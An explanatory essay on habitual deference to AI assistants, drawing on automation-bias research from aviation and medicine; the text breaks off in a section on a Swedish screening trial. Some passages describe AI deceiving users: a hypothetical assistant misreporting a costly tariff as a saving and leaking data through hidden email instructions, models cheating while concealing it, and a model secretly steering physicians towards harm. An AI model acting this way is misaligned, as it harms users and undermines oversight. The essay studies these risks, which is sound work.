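# Should AI assistants avoid training users into habitual deference?

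## What is habitual deference, and why might it be dangerous?

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and increasingly acts for its user by paying bills, booking appointments and sending email. People who use an assistant that is nearly always right tend to check it less over time. Mostly this saves effort and does no harm. But researchers who study how people work with machines have worried for decades about cases where the machine is wrong and nobody checks. Some AI safety researchers also worry that a user who has stopped checking would keep following an assistant that had begun to work against them.

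Suppose that Graham, a retired surveyor, starts using an assistant in January to manage his household bills, medicines and email. At first he checks every bill against the assistant's summary and rewrites most of its draft replies. He takes several tablets, including a blood thinner, and checks what the assistant tells him about them against the leaflets in the boxes. He finds two trivial mistakes in the first month and then none. By summer he opens only the large bills. By December he taps "approve" on everything, usually while doing something else, and no longer reads the leaflets. The following January the assistant's behaviour changes, and nobody tells him. It moves him to a more expensive electricity tariff and describes the move as a saving. It gives Graham's date of birth to a stranger who sends a friendly email. When his knee hurts, it recommends ibuprofen, although the leaflet for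 his blood thinner warns that taking the two together can cause serious bleeding.

Graham became careless because the assistant's advice was good. Bad advice would have annoyed him into staying alert. *Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how this could work. Each successful delegation makes the assistant look more reliable and the user's own judgement look less worth the trouble, so the user delegates more and practises less, which makes delegating again more attractive. The essay gives about an 80 per cent chance that this loop is real, but only about 40 per cent that it adds up to lasting disempowerment rather than the ordinary, useful offloading of small decisions. Those are one person's guesses from personal observation, but much of the disagreement about habitual deference is over whether the loop, if real, leads to lasting disempowerment.

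### Deference, trust and reliance

Deference means accepting advice because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons oneself. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives the example of a prominent physicist who teaches that matter has more than four phases. The listener believes this because the physicist seems to know the subject, without ever having verified that a Bose-Einstein condensate exists. By contrast, a friend might talk someone out of buying a downhill mountain bike by reminding them that they only want to ride five flat, paved miles to work. The buyer can see the point without relying on the friend's authority. People often accept advice for both reasons. Graham takes the ibuprofen partly because the assistant recommended it and partly because its explanation about inflammation sounded sensible.

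People rightly defer to doctors about doses and to encyclopedias about dates, and anyone who insisted on working everything out alone would know very little. Landes and colleagues note that deference is no longer justified when there is good reason to doubt the claim or the adviser.

Habitual deference is deference that has become routine and continues without a fresh judgement that the source deserves it. Suppose Graham accepts a bill summary unread in March because the last forty matched the bills, but in December he accepts one just because he always does. He acts the same way both times, and both summaries are correct. The difference is in what he would do if the summaries started to go wrong, so nobody can tell a habit from a well-founded policy just by watching a user agree with a good assistant.

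Overreliance means following a system, or delegating to it, when it is wrong or unsuited to the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour rather than a feeling. One of the paper's examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six decisions that a language model had made up. A lawyer could do that on the first day of using the tool, so overreliance doesn't require a habit. People can also defer habitually without overrelying, as Graham did for months while the assistant was right and suited to the task. The paper uses a separate term, overdependence, for the long-run pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgement. That pattern can lead to deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task.

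Trust, an attitude, is different from reliance, an action. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which much of the later work builds on, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes a person's intentions, and the person acts on those intentions only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, and a tired clerk may submit an assistant's arithmetic despite distrusting it because the workday is almost over. Researchers do not always measure trust and reliance separately. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that how often users go along with an AI's predictions has been used to measure both well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. Users who often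 go along with an AI in an experiment may therefore be confident in it, or they may just be in a hurry.

Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its reliability in a given case warrants. Suppose the assistant gets one bill summary in 200 wrong and a typical mistake costs £40. Skipping the check costs Graham an average of 20 pence a bill, which is less than most people would charge for two minutes of reading, so he is right to skip it. If the assistant has the same error rate on drug interactions, he should read the leaflet, because a single mistake could put him in hospital.

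Lee and See define terms for the ways this can fail. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It has high functional specificity when a person trusts one function and doubts another, and high temporal specificity when it changes with the system's performance. By December Graham trusts the assistant equally on bills, email and blood thinners, and that trust no longer depends on how the assistant did last week.

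### How errors get past the user

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own observation. Graham shows it if he reads the leaflet, sees the warning and takes the ibuprofen anyway because the assistant is usually right. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has so far worked well. Graham is complacent if he never checks the leaflet. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Graham is in a similar position when he approves payments while cooking.

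Taking the ibuprofen is an error of commission, which means acting on a machine's wrong advice. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Graham makes one if his repeat prescription lapses, the assistant fails to mention it, and he runs out of tablets. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) describes how such errors can arise even when the machine's record is accurate. A smart dispenser logs that someone has accessed the medicine, and a reader of the log takes this as proof that the patient swallowed it. Omissions are probably harder for a user to catch, since there is no advice to be suspicious of. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

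Both tendencies vary in strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Figures from studies of radiologists or pilots therefore will not carry over directly to someone paying an electricity bill.

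### Misaligned and compromised systems

Graham's assistant may have got worse because an update broke something. Two other possibilities matter more to the argument about habitual deference, that the assistant is misaligned or that it is compromised. A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The assistant would be misaligned if training had rewarded it for every tap on "approve" and it had come to describe all tariffs as savings because savings get approved. A compromised AI system is one whose behaviour an attacker, an insider or tampered data has altered. Even a well-trained assistant would be compromised if a fraudster hid instructions in an email that caused it to send out the date of birth.

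Mild versions of both the misalignment and the sudden change already occur. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described models that cheat on parts of a task and often do not mention it, even when the user would obviously want to know. It also observes that models' ability to make work look good seems to be improving faster than their ability to do good work, especially when the work is hard to check. In an example of sudden change, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that OpenClaw, an assistant designed to act on its own initiative, abruptly began mass-deleting the messages of Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Anyone would notice a mass deletion, but a tariff that costs £9 a month too much could go unnoticed for years.

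A year of correct summaries is decent evidence of how many accidental errors an AI assistant will make next month. It is much weaker evidence that the assistant won't mislead the user deliberately, because an assistant serving its own aim or an attacker's can place errors where the user no longer checks.

### The argument in four premises

The case that assistants should avoid training their users into habitual deference comes down to four claims:

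1. Assistants lead many users to follow them without checking.
2. This persists when the grounds for it have gone.
3. A later misaligned or compromised system could use it to cause harm that checking users would have prevented.
4. Assistants can reduce it at an acceptable cost.

The easiest evidence to collect on premise 1 is how often people follow an AI's advice, but this doesn't separate deference from considered agreement. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 per cent later reported following its advice, though some may have thought it over and agreed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that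 an exchange could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found the severe forms rare. But *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of that work by Claude's maker, Anthropic, acknowledges that snapshots of conversations cannot directly confirm harm. They also leave out what the user did next. Incident reports are weaker evidence still. Ibrahim and colleagues found that reported incidents involving overreliance rose between 2015 and 2025, but so did the use of AI. The most direct test is to plant errors in the AI's answers. If users accept wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, on matters they could have looked up, they are not checking.

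Testing persistence (premise 2) takes a longer experiment. Users first need time with a reliable assistant. The experimenter then makes it unreliable, or moves the questions to a subject it handles badly, and records how long users keep relying on it as before. There is good reason to expect them to stop quickly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises earlier work on "algorithm aversion", in which a few visible errors reduced people's trust by more than the evidence justified, so that they relied less even on superior algorithms. This may not apply to Graham, who sees no error until something hurts.

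A result from Landes and colleagues seems to point the other way. Participants first interacted with a live model that gave either sound advice or inappropriate, off-topic advice. The bad advice made no difference to how far they then followed the model on everyday moral dilemmas. One session is too short to form a habit, though, so this is better evidence that participants ignored the model's track record than that a habit of deference persists after advice turns bad. Expert opinion leans towards persistence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which pooled the judgements of 272 specialists, includes the view that overreliance grows unnoticed, reinforces itself and is extremely difficult to reverse once institutions depend on it. That is a forecast, and premise 2 needs measurements. However, premise 2 may not require the habit to last long, since one more afternoon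 is enough if the first bad instruction is to make a large bank transfer.

Premise 3 is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and it could be false in two ways. The system might be unable to exploit the habit, or it might be so good at deception that checking would not have helped. *Cautions about LLMs in human cognitive loops*, another LessWrong essay, describes a small test of the second possibility. Its author prompted o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to write deceptive arguments about machine learning, the author's own field. In an unfamiliar part of the field, the author could not find the flaw, even knowing that there was one and with a hint about where. The model's attempts failed in areas the author knew well. The test involved only one person and one old model, and today's models are far stronger, but it suggests that premise 3 is most likely to hold where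 the user can compare the advice with something outside the conversation, such as a leaflet, a bank statement or a phone call to the sender. Researchers could test the premise by giving a deliberately harmful assistant to two groups, one that checks its advice and one that does not, and comparing the damage.

The obvious evidence for premise 4 is a controlled comparison of designs, and the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports one. Researchers gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US either no AI help, advice they had to click for, advice by default, or advice that encouraged them to reflect, then tested their decisions for four well-known biases. Whether the AI helped depended on its design and on the bias. A full account of a design's drawbacks would also count the time users spend and the correct advice they reject. *Designing Automation Boundaries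 for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* notes that asking users to confirm each step can preserve oversight of their medicines but may add effort to routine use.

How much effort is acceptable depends partly on values, which no trial can settle. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, proposes that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Graham, in his first January, might well have said that he got the assistant so that he could stop reading electricity bills, but it is less obvious that he would have said the same about the leaflets.

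## What did aviation teach about people who monitor reliable machines?

Airline pilots spend much of a flight monitoring an autopilot. Psychologists were studying this kind of monitoring long before language models existed, so some of the oldest evidence that people stop checking reliable machines comes from flight simulators, cockpits and one well-documented cruise ship accident.

In the usual account of complacency, a pilot gradually monitors an automated system less without ever deciding to stop. After fifty checks the pilot has found nothing wrong, and each check has taken a few seconds away from talking to air traffic control or planning the descent, where attention is obviously useful. The checks get shorter and rarer, which seems adequate because the machine is still working. When it finally fails, it does so in a long gap between checks, or the pilot glances at the right instrument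 and doesn't take in what it shows.

### Missed failures in the simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental support for this account. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

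After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at spotting automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability, so they were able to see the failures but missed them when they had other things to do. The constant condition also included automation that was consistently poor, so a good record can't be the whole explanation. People seem to pay less attention to automation when its reliability doesn't change, even if it is poor enough to need closer monitoring.

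The automation in that experiment failed repeatedly, whereas a real aircraft system may run for years without trouble. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested a more realistic case, in which the automation failed just once, either early or late in a session. When people had several tasks at once, fewer of them noticed the late failure than the early one. A single session is still far shorter than a pilot's career.

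These experiments measured errors of omission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) also measured errors of commission, and compared people with an automated aid to people without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced waypoints and gauge problems and recommended a response. Out of 100 such events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

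| Average per participant | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | no aid to follow |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid followed none of its wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent, yet they still followed it when the gauges in front of them showed something else. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

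Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They got about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid was wrong. The aid helped them if every mistake is equally serious, but if a mistake on one of those 12 events was twice as serious as an ordinary one, they would have been better off without it. Average accuracy is therefore of little use in judging whether a fallible aid is worth having, unless one also knows which mistakes are the most serious.

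### Experience, partners and instructions

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found both complacency and automation bias among experts as well as novices, so carelessness among students in laboratory studies is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

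Parasuraman and Manzey trace both problems largely to attention. The operator looks at the underlying information too seldom, or looks at it but gives it too little weight. This would explain why simple practice doesn't help, since someone who practises watching a reliable machine mostly finds nothing wrong. The strength of the effect depends on the person, the machine and the person's other tasks.

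A second experiment in Skitka's report tested remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Having a partner didn't reduce either kind of error, and neither did putting the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Telling students that they must verify instructions didn't reliably help either. Explaining the two kinds of error helped somewhat: students who got the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. The review is therefore right that training cannot prevent automation bias entirely, but a little too pessimistic if it means that training cannot reduce it. Drills that include deliberate machine failures are a different kind of training from explaining errors.

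### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard, and it later ran aground. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using its position from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About an hour after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating position from the ship's speed and compass heading. The autopilot could no longer correct for the wind and sea, which began to push the ship west of its track.

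The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and then displayed SOL and DR, which meant it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The letters were very small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had never connected one. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The map on the console kept showing the ship in the middle of its lane.

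The bridge had several ways of catching a wrong position, but most were not independent of the GPS. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and would sound a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, both relied on the same compass and speed log, so they agreed. The captain required officers to plot the ship's position on a chart by hand every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. Its screen was showing SOL and DR, and all of them testified that they had not seen the letters. The Loran-C, a separate radio navigation receiver, showed the ship's true position when the captain had it checked after the grounding. The second officer had regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. Two other officers said they had compared the receivers from time to time, but the NTSB concluded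 that nobody had done so deliberately.

At about 6.45 pm on 10 June the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck some 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare on the water kept him from identifying it by eye, but he trusted the displays and thought he didn't need to. The second officer took over at 8 pm and never saw the next buoy, but he told the master he had, reasoning that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket Island, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. At 10.25 pm the ship ran onto a shoal about 17 miles from where he thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB found that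 the crew had failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours.

The investigators blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, along with poor training, the design of the system and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. They suggested that after the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, the officers may have believed they no longer needed a second source for the ship's position. Someone had also left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual three metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

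The GPS had also failed before, which probably made things worse. When something blocked the antenna's view of the satellites, the map jumped about on the radar screen and the loud alarm usually went off. The crew called this "chopping" and had a routine for dealing with it. Their many experiences of GPS failure all suggested that they would notice one, and they came to rely on the alarm and stopped reading the receiver's status display. Graham, who found two trivial mistakes in his assistant's first month, could likewise wrongly conclude that he will notice any mistake it makes.

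### What operators lose

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described much of this twelve years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a display on which almost nothing happens. One traditional remedy is to make them keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, which is more or less what the officers of the Royal Majesty did every hour.

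Taking over is harder still, because operators must do it without recent practice, when something strange is happening. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. She also noted that if a company installs a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may have no way to tell whether a given decision is good. This problem looks worse for AI assistants than it did for control rooms in 1983.

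Bainbridge argued mostly from examples and general psychology. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to test whether people cope worse with failures when the machine does more. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people performed worse when the automation failed and understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. For an assistant, that is roughly the step from listing the available electricity tariffs to picking one and asking Graham to tap "approve".

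Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, studied which skills fade by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these mental tasks. The study did not follow the same pilots over time, so some may never have been good at the mental tasks. If the pattern is right, it is bad news for users of AI assistants, because most of what an assistant takes over is mental work.

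### Is complacency a mistake?

Some researchers dislike the word "complacency". Moray and Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on an aviation safety blog). In their view, nobody can watch everything at once, so even an ideal monitor, who checks each instrument as often as its failure rate and the stakes justify, will sometimes miss a failure that happens between checks. To show that operators were complacent, one would have to show that they checked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

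A simple model gives a rough idea of how often that is. Suppose that each check costs *c*, the machine fails *λ* times an hour on average, and every hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs *D*. Someone who checks every *T* hours spends *c*/*T* an hour on checking. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so undetected failures cost about *λDT*/2 an hour. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / *λD*).

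If a check costs $1, the machine fails once in 1,000 hours and an unnoticed failure costs $20 an hour, the best interval between checks is 10 hours. If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval is 100 hours. So the critics are right that people should check a reliable machine less, but people should reduce checks much more slowly than the failure rate falls. They should also check more often when an unnoticed failure would cost more. Near a shoal, where it might cost $2,000 an hour, they should check the original machine every hour.

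By this standard, the officers of the Royal Majesty had some excuse for relaxing in the open ocean but very little near Nantucket. The lookouts had also brought warnings to the second officer, so he didn't have to seek them out.

The simulator results give mixed support to the idea that people were rationing their attention. People caught failures easily when they had only one task, which fits the idea. But in Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid paid less attention to the gauges, which should have left them more for steering. They steered no better than students without the aid and found the work just as hard, so some of the attention they saved apparently wasn't put to good use.

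Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that blaming missed errors on "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people miss them, and so lead organisations to favour training and new procedures that do not address all the causes. On the Royal Majesty, connecting the external alarm would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda, whatever they believed about GPS.

### What carries over to assistants

Ship's officers and airline pilots are licensed professionals responsible for other people's lives. If they stop checking, an untrained person paying bills at home probably will too. But Graham's task is easier in one way, because a pilot has to monitor several things at once, in real time, while most emails can wait. The participants in the 1993 experiment caught failures easily when they had nothing else to do, so a user who sets aside ten quiet minutes might catch many of the assistant's mistakes.

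Pilots and officers also monitor narrow systems. A GPS receiver produces a position, which a second instrument can confirm. An assistant gives advice on subjects as different as tariffs, medicines and knee problems, often with no comparable way to check it. Graham could ask it to double-check its own answer, but that may be no better than comparing two dead-reckoning positions that come from the same compass, and he would do better to check the leaflet in the medicine box.

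The experiments lasted hours at most, and participants became complacent within about 20 minutes. These results support the claim that people stop checking, at least when they are busy. They are weak evidence about whether a habit built up over a year would survive a visible failure, because many participants never noticed that the machine had failed.

The biggest difference is that nothing in the aviation research was trying to deceive anyone. The antenna cable would have come loose whether or not the officers were still comparing receivers, and the aid in Skitka's experiment gave its wrong instructions on a fixed schedule. A misaligned or compromised assistant could choose where to err, so people would probably miss more of its errors than participants missed in the simulators.

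## What happens when doctors use aids that are sometimes wrong?

Hospitals had software that advised doctors long before they had language models. A clinical decision support system might warn that two drugs interact or suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, and the doctor can accept or ignore the advice. Graham's situation is closer to this than to a ship's bridge, because he also receives advice and decides whether to act on it. These systems tend to improve doctors' performance. But Goddard (2012) noted in the doctoral thesis *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* that researchers knew relatively little about how inaccurate advice affects doctors' decisions.

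Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's systematic review *Automation bias* (2012) searched 13,821 papers and kept 74, from healthcare, aviation and other fields. It found that wrong advice from a clinical system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. If doctors would otherwise have got 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice on all 100 would raise that to about 25. Those extra errors matter, but the doctors would not be following the system blindly, since they would still get about 75 cases right despite its advice.

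The review linked automation bias to a person's style of thinking, confidence, experience with the task and trust in the system. It also linked the bias to heavy workloads, complicated tasks and time pressure, which fits the results from the flight simulators.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, which runs from nothing suspicious to almost certainly cancer and guides what happens to the patient next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a newly developed AI system. The researchers simulated the system, which let them control when it was wrong. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

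| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would conclude that its junior radiologists were as good as its senior ones. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* adds that the inexperienced readers were less confident in their own grades. They were also much more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. In a clinic,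 such errors would tend to cause needless worry and extra tests rather than missed cancers.

These falls can't be compared directly with Goddard's much smaller figure of 26 per cent, because Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones. The gap therefore includes the help radiologists got from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers the comparison strong within the experiment but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The simulated AI was also wrong on 30 per cent of the later mammograms, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a real product that was wrong so often. But radiologists who had used a good product for a year would have much more reason to trust it than ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists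 in the study.

A smaller experiment isolates the harm better, because the same people read the same scans with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery, on 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 with it, so in at least 12 readings the false alarm seems to have turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

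With only nine readers, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, especially as the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were not. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient safety magazine, suggests one reason why findings on experience conflict. Doctors who know a task well trust their own decisions more and rely on technology less, while doctors who know the technology well can become desensitised, doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes. A radiologist who uses an AI product every day gains both kinds of experience. Graham gains mostly the second kind, because a year of tapping "approve" teaches him much more about the assistant than about blood thinners. Expertise may also matter less when the errors are deliberate. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), a model secretly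 instructed to steer physicians towards harmful choices often succeeded, and clinical experience gave no clear protection.

### Trained physicians and ChatGPT

Unlike a BI-RADS grade, a language model's diagnosis can come with an explanation in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether physicians who had learned about the weaknesses of language models would still follow a model's wrong advice.

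The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wanted, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left these recommendations unmodified for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning, based on the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

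The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given error-free ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1 per cent of cases compared with 90.5 per cent, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

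These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the flawed recommendations did no harm in the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on the cases where the model was wrong. Consulting the model was optional. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of the participants in each group consulted it, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably greater.

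The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the AI training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. After 20 hours of training, these physicians were still vulnerable when the errors were plausible and time was short. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested ways to match physicians' scrutiny to the model's reliability, and *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) tried out a practical exercise for medical students.

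A sceptic could also say that the trial has little to do with automation, since the physicians might have followed the same wrong diagnoses from a respected colleague. Some evidence supports this. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report on Bioengineer.org, describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty who adopted advice at nearly identical rates whether they thought it came from an AI or a human specialist. They may have judged the advice on its content, or deferred equally to both sources. If they judged the content, "automation bias" is the wrong name for what happened, and it is more accurate to say that a convincing argument misled them. The patient gets the wrong treatment either way, but the remedy may differ, because reminding people that a machine can be wrong will not help much if the argument itself convinces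 them.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

All of these experiments measured what doctors do while the aid is giving advice. A colonoscopy study looked at what they do without it, which is closer to the question of whether a habit persists.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer later. AI software can mark anything in the video that looks like a polyp. After four Polish centres introduced such software, their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared these with colonoscopies done before the software arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4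 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of about a fifth.

The drop is alarming if the AI caused it, but the study was observational and compared different patients in two periods. Anything else that changed between those periods, such as workload or the kind of patient who came in, could have lowered the rate. Randomly assigning some endoscopists to work without AI throughout would have dealt with most of these problems.

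Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a rougher measure than the adenoma detection rate. Among the seven inexperienced endoscopists, that share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Among the six experienced endoscopists, it was 28.3 per cent before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before.

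Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also cite research that found doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the software is on. If the Polish doctors kept scanning less when the software was off, the problem would be a habit of attention, and they might recover from it faster than from a loss of skill.

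This is a reasonable guess, but the Norwegian study is too small to rule out lasting harm. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That phase also came an average of about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Together, the two studies give some reason to think that people search less carefully while an aid is part of their routine, and rather less reason to think that this lasts long after the aid is gone.

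### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI support helps comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that, in the AI group, software first sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate risk score, and two read those with a high score. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

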